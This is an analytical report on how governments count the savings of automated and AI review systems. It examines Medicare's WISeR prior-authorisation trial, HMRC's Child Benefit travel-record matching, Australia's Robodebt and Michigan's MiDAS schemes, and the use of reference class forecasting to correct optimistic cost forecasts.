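In each state, one technology company reviews the requests, using AI and its own clinicians. If a doctor treats a patient without submitting a request, the same company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. A clinician must confirm every refusal.

CMS (2025) presented the model as protection for patients and taxpayers from unnecessary care and fraud. It cited an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending and noted that private insurers already use AI in such reviews. Unnecessary procedures also expose patients to infection and anxiety, so a correct refusal can help the patient as well as save money. In its financial report for 2025, CMS called the existing prior authorisation system "broken", with patients often waiting much too long,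 but argued that prior authorisation is valuable if the government limits it to services at high risk of fraud and abuse.

### How the companies earn their fee

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the fee for each refused request:

Fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid, over the previous 12 months, for a visit that included the service. CMS uses an average because nobody can know what a doctor would have billed for a treatment that did not happen. The discount is the share of bills for that service that Medicare's ordinary contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's scores on measures such as accuracy and speed. If the company refuses a bill after treatment, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount it would have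 paid on that bill.

With an invented benchmark of $2,000, a discount of 10% and the middle quality score:

$2,000 × 90% × 25% × 95% = $427.50

This baseline is more careful than the list prices and contract ceilings behind the OneGov and DOGE totals. CMS starts from prices Medicare paid, and the discount removes refusals that would have happened anyway.

The quality multiplier is a much weaker incentive. In this example, a company with the best score earns $450 per refusal and one with the worst earns $405, so the worst company needs about 11% more refusals to earn as much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the programme, also objects that a low score costs a company so little. Medicare's ordinary contractors don't have this incentive to refuse payments, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

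CMS has stronger tools than the multiplier. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the trial. The company also has to cover the cost of another review each time a doctor resubmits a request, which gives it a reason to get the first decision right.

### What happens after a refusal

A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and can ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. The company earns no fee if it approves the request within 120 days. It also loses the fee if an appeal succeeds, and CMS takes back any fee it has already paid.

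These rules remove many wrong refusals from the count, but only if someone appeals. Medicare's appeal rights apply to bills, so a doctor who wants to appeal has to treat the patient without approval, send the bill and wait for Medicare to reject it. A hospital that won't risk an unpaid procedure therefore can't appeal. If the patient then goes without the treatment, the refusal stays in the total as averted spending, whether or not it was correct.

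The 120-day limit has a similar effect. If a doctor gives up and asks again after four months, CMS treats this as a new request. Under the guide's criteria, the company appears to keep its fee for the first refusal even if it approves the second request and Medicare pays for the treatment. In that case the refusal only delayed the spending.

The benchmark also leaves out what Medicare pays for alternative treatments. CMS requires the companies to suggest suitable alternatives when they refuse a treatment, and Medicare will cover many of those. If a patient who can't have a $2,000 procedure gets $600 of physiotherapy, Medicare saves $1,400, but the fee calculation still starts from $2,000.

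### The first months of WISeR

Even the number of refusals is uncertain. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports that two companies refused 5,944 requests in three months. EFF, whose lawsuit produced the records, puts refusals by two companies over the first three months at more than 20,000. If each refusal averted $2,000 in spending, an invented figure, the first count would imply savings of about $12 million and the second more than $40 million. The two counts may cover different companies or count different things, and neither shows how many refusals the companies later reversed.

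The best evidence on reversals comes from Texas, where Cohere Health reviews the requests. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere approved roughly 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, so it eventually approved more than half of those it hadn't approved at first. Counting averted spending from the first round would have more than doubled the lasting figure. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) compares the 84% with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. That gap is weak evidence of wrongful refusals, since CMS chose the 13 services because it thought doctors overused them.

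The most detailed figures on delay come from Washington State. CMS expects a decision within three days, but at the University of Washington's hospitals decisions took 15 to 20 days on average in April 2026, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. A state hospital association survey of 16 hospitals found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange were taking four to eight weeks. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a critical report by Senator Cantwell, a Democrat, includes both sets of figures, which come from hospitals that have an interest in fewer checks. But CMS's own records also show serious delays. In February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. One request in the records that EFF obtained went unanswered for 83 days.

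The case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman, shows how the figures leave out delay. Virtix Health, the Washington company, refused him a spinal injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after his doctor first asked. In the meantime he could not drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife. Because the company reversed its decision within 120 days, it earned no fee, and his case adds nothing to averted spending or to any cost total.

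The hospitals in the survey also reported hiring staff to handle the paperwork. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, interviewed a wound-care team that spent months appealing a refusal that came with an inaccurate explanation, while treating the patient without payment. CMS has tried to limit such burdens by exempting doctors who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90% of them approved.

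Some of these problems come from a rushed start. The Ohio company, Innovaccer, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. CMS launched anyway. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March, but cautions that the letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care.

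CMS could not settle even the first quarter's fees before the end of July 2026, because it waits at least 120 days for resubmissions. CMS's actuaries have estimated the model's likely impact, and EFF has published the estimate along with the other records. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), the health policy research group KFF expected a modest effect in the first year. Much of the recent growth in spending on these services came from the price of skin substitutes, which prior authorisation does not change.

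The record of the CMS Innovation Center, which runs WISeR, is also a reason for caution. Congress created the center to test ways of cutting costs, but CBO's *Federal Budgetary Effects of the Activities of the Center for Medicare* (2023) found that it had raised net federal spending in its first decade. Its trials can produce savings on some services and still cost more overall. WISeR may end before anyone can tell whether it saves money overall. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, but a House committee has backed a ban on funding WISeR, and the temporary law that pays for it expires on 11 December.

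### Child Benefit and travel records

The British government made a more obvious version of the mistake. HMRC pays Child Benefit to families in the UK, who normally lose it if they spend more than eight weeks abroad. In August 2025 the government announced that HMRC would compare claims with international travel records to find parents who had emigrated, and forecast savings of £350 million over five years. This was data matching, with no machine learning, but a fraud-detection model also produces a list of suspects, and officials can make the same error of treating them as confirmed cases.

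The forecast followed a pilot in which 15 investigators stopped payments to about 2,600 claimants and reported a saving of £17 million, or about £6,500 per claimant. A family with two children received roughly £2,250 a year, so the figure must include years of future payments, past payments that HMRC hoped to recover, or both. Wrongly stopping one claimant's payments could therefore add several thousand pounds to the reported saving.

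HMRC then stopped payments to about 23,500 families, many of whom still lived in the UK. The travel records often showed a departure and no return, for example because a family in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin. Other families had booked a flight and not taken it. HMRC apologised, restored payments with arrears, and said it would check payroll records and give families time to reply before stopping their payments. More than 60% of the families proved eligible. HMRC should have taken the pilot as a warning, since reportedly close to half of the families flagged in it were still living in the UK.

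Assume, for a rough calculation, that every family had two children:

23,500 × £2,250 = about £53 million a year

Removing 60% of the families reduces the £53 million to about £21 million, before costs. Even that may be too high, because some of the remaining families may not have emigrated but only failed to answer a letter. Most of the mistakes came to light because families, journalists and MPs complained and HMRC reviewed the cases. Without that review, the £53 million would have looked like a success. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the recovery of supposed welfare debts, went much more badly wrong before the government stopped it.

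### Correcting the figure

Suppose an office uses an AI model to screen 5,000 claims of £500 each and refuses 1,000 of them. Of those refusals, 300 are wrong. In 100 of these cases the claimant appeals and the office restores the payment. The other 200 claimants never appeal. The office pays the model's vendor 25% of the value of the refused claims, excluding payments restored on appeal.

| Step | Change | Remaining |
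| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross averted spending (1,000 × £500) | | £500,000 |
| Payments restored on appeal (100 × £500) | −£50,000 | £450,000 |
| Wrong refusals that nobody appealed (200 × £500) | −£100,000 | £350,000 |
| Staff and claimants' time on appeals (100 × £200) | −£20,000 | £330,000 |
| Delay for people who won their appeals (100 × £150) | −£15,000 | £315,000 |
| Delay for people whose claims were approved (4,000 × £10) | −£40,000 | £275,000 |
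| Vendor's fee (25% of £450,000) | −£112,500 | £162,500 |

Correct refusals averted £350,000 of spending, and the net saving is £162,500, slightly less than a third of the gross figure. Delaying approved claims costs only £10 per claim, but the total is higher than the cost of delays to appellants because the office makes everyone wait. The vendor's fee includes £25,000 for refusing people who were entitled to the money.

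The £100,000 in the third row is a real cash saving for the department, but the claimants lose the same amount, so the public as a whole gains nothing. An honest account could show it on its own line, labelled as money the office owes.

An office can fill in the first two rows from its own records. Finding the 200 uncontested mistakes takes more work, and successful appeals are a poor guide to them. Terzo's outlet, 24/7 Wall St., reports that Medicare Advantage plans refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, that only one in ten refusals was appealed, and that four in five appeals succeeded. The successful appeals show that about 8% of all refusals were wrong, or at least that better paperwork would have changed the decision. If the uncontested refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the overall error rate would be 80%. The true rate is probably somewhere between, because people with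 strong cases are more likely to appeal, but that range is too wide for estimating savings.

The remedy is to check a random sample of refusals that nobody contested. In the invented office, 900 refusals stand after appeals. If independent reviewers re-examine 100 of them and find 22 wrong, the office can estimate that about 200 of the 900 are wrong. With a sample that small, the cost of wrong refusals could be anywhere from roughly £60,000 to £140,000. Reviewing 400 would about halve that range. CMS already audits the WISeR companies' decisions, so it should be able to produce such a rate. In June 2026 a group of House members asked when it would release the first audit (DelBene, Bera and colleagues, 2026). Lawmakers also asked how many decisions reviewers had overturned, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

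### The case for counting averted spending

Improper payments are real losses. A parent who has moved abroad permanently and still receives £2,250 a year will probably keep receiving it until somebody checks, so counting only the first month would understate what a correct decision to stop the payments saves. If offices could not count refusals at all, a fraud team would appear to cost money and save none, and a finance ministry looking for cuts might close it.

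Averted spending also leaves out deterrence. A doctor who knows that someone will review a doubtful procedure may stop proposing it, which saves Medicare the whole price without a refusal. WISeR pays the companies nothing for this. If a company's reviews deterred every unjustified request, it would earn no fees, even though the trial would have done what CMS wanted.

Comparing total spending on the 13 services with spending in similar states outside the trial would capture the effect of deterrence. But it would also count as savings any injection that a patient needed but didn't get because the doctor decided the paperwork wasn't worth it. Even a perfect audit of refusals would miss these cases, because nothing was refused. To find them, CMS would have to review medical records, including those of patients for whom no one sent a request.

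## Robodebt: forecast savings and final costs

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that reviewed past welfare payments and asked people to return money. It raised debts automatically by averaging people's yearly income over fortnights, using data matching and simple division but no machine learning. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later worked out what the scheme had saved and cost, which has been done for few AI systems.

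According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the government budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22, but the commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The government accepted that figure. A further settlement has since roughly doubled the loss.

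### How averaging created debts

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits, compared the income each person had declared while on benefits with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match, DHS asked the person to explain online. If the person didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a set of extracts on an advocacy group's website, describes these steps.

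Australian law bases entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging gives the right answer only for someone with a steady income. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, $26,000 in total, and claims nothing. From January to June she has no work and receives $500 a fortnight from an invented benefit, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in a fortnight.

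What she was owed: 13 fortnights × $500 = $6,500, which is what she received.

What the system assumes she earned: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 every fortnight.

What it decides she was owed: $500 − 50% × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 a fortnight.

Alleged debt: 13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850.

She owes nothing, but DHS asks her for $5,850 and can add a 10% penalty. If her employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the system would have divided by 13 and found no debt. Employers' dates were not always right, though, and DHS no longer checked them. Compliance officers used to examine the file and ask the employer if necessary, but under Robodebt people had to prove their own earnings, for periods up to five years earlier. If they failed, DHS could deduct the debt from their benefits, take their tax refunds or send debt collectors.

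DHS had used averaging before, but seldom, and usually when the recipient agreed that the average matched their real income.

### What the government expected to save

In the 2015–16 Budget, the government first forecast savings of $1.7 billion over five years from better fraud prevention, debt recovery and automation, according to the Australian Treasury's *Part 2*. DHS would get $204.9 million to do the work, according to Arthur of the Parliamentary Library. In December 2015 the government extended the income matching and expected to save another $1.3 billion, Information Age reported. A year later it forecast a further $2.1 billion over four years, according to The New Daily's *Debt to swell under the Coalition* (2016). These forecasts do not add up exactly to the commission's $4.772 billion because some of the packages included other measures.

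The first forecast relied on 866,857 mismatches between tax and welfare records from 2010 to 2013. To recover $1.7 billion from those cases alone, DHS would have needed an average of about $1,960 per case, including cases where nothing was owed. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 mismatches for each of those years, and the commission thought these staff had probably found most of the overpayments. DHS extrapolated from the best cases to the rest, which is a form of selection bias.

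The forecast also assumed that almost all reviews would take place online. The online system failed badly, and DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

By then the government had committed the savings, saying in the 2015–16 Budget that they would go towards repairing the budget and paying for other policies. Before the 2016 election the governing parties relied on $2.3 billion of welfare savings in their costings, according to SBS News' *Govt launches fresh welfare crackdown*. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, had doubted as early as December 2015 that there was another $2 billion to find, The Canberra Times reported.

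### What the scheme cost

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero. The commission's report, as Self Employed Australia quotes it, puts the refunds at $746 million to about 381,000 people and the total written off at $1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, gives slightly different figures of $1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, of which the 381,000 had paid almost $752 million. The refunds are therefore almost certainly part of the total, and about $1 billion of the debts was never paid.

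*New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, lists about $112 million in compensation in 2022 and a new settlement of $475 million. The government agreed to the new settlement in September 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. The new settlement also covers $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a briefing by the financial regulator APRA, puts the commission's budget at about $30 million.

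| Item | Amount | Year | Did the government pay cash? | In a savings report filed in early 2017? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds of debts people had paid | $746 million | 2020 | Yes, by returning their money | No. Money collected by then would have counted as a saving |
| Debts cancelled before anyone paid them | About $1,005 million | 2020 | No | No. Debts raised by then would have counted as progress |
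| First compensation | $112 million | 2022 | Yes | No |
| Royal Commission | About $30 million | 2022–23 | Yes | No |
| New settlement, with legal and administrative costs | Up to $548.5 million | 2025–26 | Yes, mostly from October 2026 | No |
| Running, suspending and closing the scheme | $971 million | Estimated in 2023 | Mostly | Only the running costs so far, and only if the rules required a net figure |

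The column adds up to $3.4 billion, which is much too high. The government was never owed the cancelled debts, so dropping them cost it only the paperwork. The refunds returned money it should not have taken. The compensation and the commission's budget are probably already in the $971 million, because the costs chapter of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* covers both.

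A better estimate adds only the new settlement to the commission's net figure:

$565 million + $548.5 million = about $1.11 billion

News reports have often mixed these categories. SBS News' *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* calls the 2020 deal a payout of more than $1.8 billion. The government paid out about $858 million, of which $112 million was compensation and the rest was refunds of money people had paid. More than half of those who received compensation got less than $300, and one in four got less than $50, according to Money's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

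The $971 million includes staff time spent reviewing and reversing debts, but the Attorney-General's Department gives no separate figure for it. As a rough guide, two hours for each of the 433,000 people at $50 an hour would cost $43 million. The total excludes the recipients' own time, which would add $54 million at five hours each and $25 an hour.

### What officials knew by early 2017

During 2016, DHS managers told their minister about record numbers of reviews and large savings, but left out their own staff's concerns and the faults in the system.

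The Australian Treasury's *Appendix A*, a table from the December 2016 budget update, lists about $11 million a year under the expanded crackdown for the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, presumably because ministers expected more appeals. The money went to a different department's portfolio, so a DHS savings report would not have included this cost.

DHS reported that about 80% of the initial letters it sent from July to December 2016 led to a debt. Critics called this a 20% error rate, and DHS denied any error in the letters. The figure did not measure accuracy, because anyone who ignored the letter got a debt automatically, and the 80% could therefore include any number of people who owed nothing. As with refused claims, measuring the error rate would require checking a sample of cases.

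DHS had checked some debts this way in 2014, before the scheme began. Just over 95% of the averaged debts it checked differed from the amount that staff had calculated manually. Some of the differences may have been small, but the result was a clear reason to stop and measure them. The Attorney-General's Department's summary describes many other warnings, and these are the main ones:

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
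| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaged debts might not be lawful | DHS took the references to averaging out of its proposal, and Cabinet approved it |
| May–June 2015 | In a pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond, far more than the budget assumed | Staff drafted a brief for the head of DHS, and a manager stopped it |
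| 2016 and January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her managers and then the head of DHS that the process could not calculate debts properly | The head of DHS did not engage with her concerns |
| January 2017 | The acting head of DHS asked for legal advice on averaging | The permanent head had the work stopped |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the scheme's legality | Officials withheld the 2014 advice at first, then gave a false explanation of it |
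| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it was not enough evidence of a debt | DHS did not appeal, and carried on |
| By June 2017 | The consultants PwC had almost finished a critical report | The head of DHS decided that they should not deliver it |

In December 2016, ACOSS also warned publicly in its *Summary of new major MYEFO 2016-17 measures affecting low income households* that DHS was sending up to 20,000 letters a week and that people had to prove they did not owe the money. Complaints then rose enough to strain the department's system for handling them.

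The pilot results alone were enough to correct the forecast. If 60% of people would not respond, DHS would base about 60% of its debts on averaging, and those debts were probably wrong. Assuming the debts were of similar size, removing them from the $2.1 billion forecast leaves $840 million. The legal advice made even that figure doubtful, since a court might order refunds.

Tribunal decisions gave less warning than they should have because each ruling cancelled one person's debt and left the scheme as it was. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous rulings rejected averaging while the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish first-instance decisions in an accessible form, so people with the same problem could not easily learn of them. The number of successful appeals would also have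 looked tiny beside the number of debts. A savings report needs to include why the government lost appeals as well as how many it lost, because one ruling that the method is unlawful matters more than a low appeal rate.

Some official documents from 2017 were reassuring. The Department of Social Services had new legal advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. In April the Ombudsman published a report that relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then quoted the report in their defence. The commission found that the new advice was wrong and that its author had been under pressure. A "legal risks" box in the savings report would have achieved little, because the officials filling it in were the ones hiding the earlier advice.

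In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice on averaging. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised. The government's most senior legal adviser gave an opinion in September 2019, and the averaging stopped about seven weeks later. The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the start of 2017, nearly three years before averaging ended.

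The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations. Two would require officials to write down the assumptions behind a savings forecast like Robodebt's and give them to the finance department for testing. Another suggests a body to audit automated decisions. These would help, but none requires the government to publish what a measure actually saved.

### Harms without a price

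The commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after DHS pursued them for debts. It knew of another death that appeared to result from one of the scheme's letters, and it was confident there were others. By July 2017 the responsible minister knew that at least two people had died and that their families partly blamed the scheme, but he did not order a full review.

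Services Australia could not say how many people had died, and the commission accepted that reliable figures would be hard to gather. A death can have several causes, and a welfare agency may never learn of it.

Governments put a money value on preventing deaths when they decide, for example, whether to rebuild a dangerous road. They can't use that value to calculate a total for Robodebt because they don't have the number of deaths. The method is also meant for small risks spread over many people, before anyone knows who will be hurt. Using it afterwards, for people whose names the department knows, would produce a figure that means little to the families and that a large enough saving could appear to outweigh.

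Other harms were less extreme but affected far more people. Recipients told the commission about fear, shame and a lasting loss of trust in government. Ministers had talked about welfare fraud without separating it from honest mistakes, so people with false debts felt accused of a crime. The evidence showed that there was very little fraud. Staff suffered as well, and one reported being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder after taking distressing calls.

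A department can still count some of what happened. DHS could have published how many letters it sent to people whose files recorded a mental illness or a crisis, and how many of those people got help from staff. Its files had markers for this, but DHS ignored some of them and, for part of the scheme, offered that help only to people with a current marker. In one case, it had known since 2015 that a man was suicidal but had not marked his file. Where a count is impossible, a department can put a written description beside the total.

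### Should one disaster count against ordinary systems?

Average savings from government automation may look good only because the disasters are left out. Suppose a government runs 200 automated systems and each saves $5 million a year after costs. Together they save $1 billion a year, but a single failure like Robodebt would cost more than that. Separate reports on each system would have counted Robodebt as a success in 2016, and if reporting on a failed system stops when it closes, readers will see only the 199 successes.

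Michigan's unemployment agency similarly used a system called MiDAS from 2013 to 2015 to accuse people of fraud automatically, in some cases after spreading their quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks. It charged penalties of up to four times the disputed amount. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings that no employee had checked, more than nine in ten did not involve fraud. As in Australia, the money collected looked like a gain until the refunds began. The state did not agree to a $20 million settlement until 2022.

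Another view is that evaluations of other government AI tools should not include a share of Robodebt's losses. Robodebt relied on an unlawful method, and officials had been told so before it started. Most government AI tools don't have that problem. A meeting assistant that makes things up can embarrass a department, but it can't take anyone's tax refund. Counting part of Robodebt's losses against such tools would make useful ones look bad for reasons unrelated to how they work, and would push departments back to manual processes, which are also prone to error. One case is also weak evidence of how often such disasters happen.

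A government that publishes a total for all its systems should include the failures in full, for as long as their costs continue. Robodebt closed in June 2020, but its individually assessed compensation payments are not due to start until mid-2028. A report on a single system should take Robodebt into account if the system shares the features that made Robodebt so expensive. It could take money from people, leave them to prove the mistake, and make thousands of decisions before anyone checked a sample. A fraud model that stops benefits without a caseworker's review has all three features, even if its predictions are far better than Robodebt's income averaging.

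## Correcting forecasts with the record of past projects

The Australian government forecast almost 12 times the savings that Robodebt achieved. Few forecasts miss by that much, but forecasts for public projects tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. Transport planners developed a correction that starts from the results of finished projects instead of the plan for the new one. Officials can use it for an AI system if they can find enough similar earlier projects.

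### Planning from the inside

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a habit they called the planning fallacy. People estimate how long a job will take by thinking through the steps of their own plan, and give little weight to how long similar jobs have taken. Kahneman later called this the inside view. Someone who takes the outside view looks at how comparable projects turned out before considering the plan.

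Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, a paper on forecasting by planners, cites an experience of Kahneman's as an example. In the 1970s he joined a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. The members privately estimated how long it would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

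A plan contains only the steps its author can foresee. A department buying an AI system will allow for the purchase, staff training and connecting the system to the case files. It probably won't allow for the vendor withdrawing the model, the project manager leaving, or half the case files turning out to be scanned handwriting. Each of these is unlikely, but there are so many possible problems that something usually goes wrong.

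### Roads, railways and the British Treasury

In 2002 the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, with Holm and Buhl, published *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, a study of 258 transport projects worth US$90 billion. Nine out of ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was about 28%. In 2005 the same researchers compared forecast and actual traffic. On average, new railways attracted about half the passengers forecast. Road forecasts were often wrong too, but not consistently too high.

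The British Treasury hired the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald to review two decades of its own projects. A minister told Parliament that the study would cover defence, energy, health, IT, prisons and transport, and would look at benefit shortfalls as well as cost and time (Hansard, 2001). Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, gives the main results of Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002). On average, the 50 projects cost 38% more than estimated. The average overrun was 47% for the 39 that the government had bought in the traditional way and 1% for the 11 that private investors had financed.

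The Treasury turned the review into a table of uplifts, which are percentages that planners add to a forecast. They appear in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*:

| Type of project | Uplift on cost | Uplift on time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
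| Equipment and development, including software | 10–200% | 10–54% |
| Outsourcing | 0–41% (running costs) | None |

Planners start with the higher figure, which is the average past overrun for conventional projects, not a worst case. They may reduce it as they deal with the causes of overruns listed in the guidance. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital with an estimated cost of £100 million starts with a forecast of £151 million. Its managers cut the uplift from 51% to 39% by choosing an experienced contractor, reusing a proven design and improving the business case. The forecast falls to £139 million, plus about £0.9 million for reducing the risks.

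These reductions can bring the original problem back. The Treasury says someone independent should verify the evidence before planners lower an uplift. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), submitted as evidence on a tram line that opened late and far over budget, gives the same warning, because planners' judgements of their own ability are untested at that stage.

Under HM Treasury's Green Book, as of 2026, planners should raise their estimates of cost and time and lower their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of each adjustment on their department's own past forecast errors or those of similar bodies, and may use generic uplifts only if they lack that evidence. But the official page for the generic uplifts, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), still gives values from the 2002 review. A department with no records of its own that wants to build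 an AI system would therefore start with a 200% uplift based on projects from the 1980s and 1990s.

The Department for Transport has kept its figures more up to date. It adopted its own uplifts after *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) set out how to calculate them. It later commissioned *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, which compared British projects with foreign ones, and had outside academics review that work in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021).

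### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

In 2002, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argued that the overruns were best explained by "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying", rather than by optimism (abstract reprinted in *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge*, 2013). They ruled out error because honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the estimate and shrink with experience.

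Kahneman's research suggested a more innocent explanation, since the curriculum team had no reason to deceive itself. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2022) recalls a *Harvard Business Review* editor asking which of the two explanations was right. After discussing it with Kahneman, he concluded that both were.

A planner may believe a low forecast out of honest optimism, or may know that the project will probably cost more and publish the lower figure because the higher one would lose the funding. Local governments compete for the same central money, so a planner who gives a realistic figure can lose to one who doesn't. The Treasury's term "optimism bias" covers both honest optimism and misrepresentation, because it refers to the gap between forecast and result, whatever caused it.

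The cause of a forecasting error still affects whether a better method will help. Flyvbjerg argues in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) that planners who make honest mistakes will welcome a more accurate forecast, but that where politics drives the error, "the demand for accuracy is simply not there". Kahneman was more hopeful. He told Park that starting from past results should reduce both kinds of bias, as long as an independent agency checks the forecast.

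The two views are compatible. A table of past results is harder to distort than a plan, but a planner who wants a low figure can still choose which projects go into the table. If managers hide the evidence, as they did with Robodebt's pilot, no method helps unless somebody outside the department can see it.

### Three steps and ten past projects

Reference class forecasting is the formal version of the outside view:

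1. Find a reference class of finished projects. They have to be similar enough to the new one to be informative, and there have to be enough of them to show a range of results.
2. Record how far each project missed its forecast, and put the results in order.
3. Place the new project in that range. This means deciding how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and reading off the uplift that goes with it.

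Suppose a department plans to spend £10 million on a system and finds ten similar projects with these cost overruns:

−5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 120%, 400%

| Which result to use | Uplift | Forecast for the £10 million plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median (halfway between the fifth and sixth) | 25% | £12.5 million |
| Enough to cover eight projects out of ten | 60% | £16.0 million |
| Mean (680% ÷ 10) | 68% | £16.8 million |

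Eight of the ten projects did better than the mean overrun of 68%. The project that overran by 400% contributes 40 of those 68 percentage points. If it had overrun by 130% instead, the mean would be 41%, and if it had overrun by 1,000%, the mean would be 128%. Neither change would affect the median or the eighth-smallest overrun.

The right figure depends on what the budget is for. A manager who wants an even chance of staying within budget needs £12.5 million. A minister who wants to avoid an embarrassing overrun might ask for £16 million. A finance ministry that pays for many such projects needs the mean, £16.8 million, because it also pays for the largest overruns. If it budgeted £12.5 million each for ten projects that turned out like these, it would set aside £125 million and spend £168 million. Budgeting £16 million each would still leave it £8 million short, although eight of the ten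 projects would have stayed within budget.

The Green Book also describes a P90 estimate, which nine out of ten comparable projects stay within. Here the P90 is £22 million, but the tenth project would have cost £50 million.

Ten projects are too few for a reliable answer. If they were a random sample, there would be a 14% chance that the true uplift needed to cover eight in ten projects was below 30% or above 400%. A department would want at least several dozen projects.

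### The fat tail in IT projects

The invented overruns resemble real ones in information technology. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US federal agencies and the rest from companies. They had estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them:

| | Median project | Mean |
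| --- | --- | --- |
| All projects | 1.0 times the estimate | 1.8 times |
| Private sector | 0.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Public sector | 1.0 times | 2.1 times |

The typical public IT project cost what its planners expected, but on average projects cost more than twice as much as planned. The largest overrun relative to budget was on a small job to customise workflow software. The job was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

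Statisticians call this a fat tail. In a bell-shaped distribution, such as people's heights, extreme values become vanishingly rare. The IT overruns follow a power law instead. For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, which was about one in ten, the fitted formula is:

Chance of costing more than *k* times the estimate = (*k* ÷ 2)^−1.3

The formula gives such a project a 41% chance of costing more than four times its estimate and a 12% chance of costing more than ten times. However far over budget the project already is, its cost has roughly a 40% chance of doubling again. Above ten times, the data contain even more extreme cases than the formula predicts. A government that runs hundreds of IT projects should expect some of these every few years, but a planner who assumes a bell curve will treat them as flukes.

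The researchers think the tail comes from dependencies between IT systems. In their computer simulation, a fault in one component could set off faults in connected components. Most of these chains were short, but a few were very long. If they are right, an AI tool that only summarises documents should have a thinner tail than one that reads case files, updates records and triggers payments.

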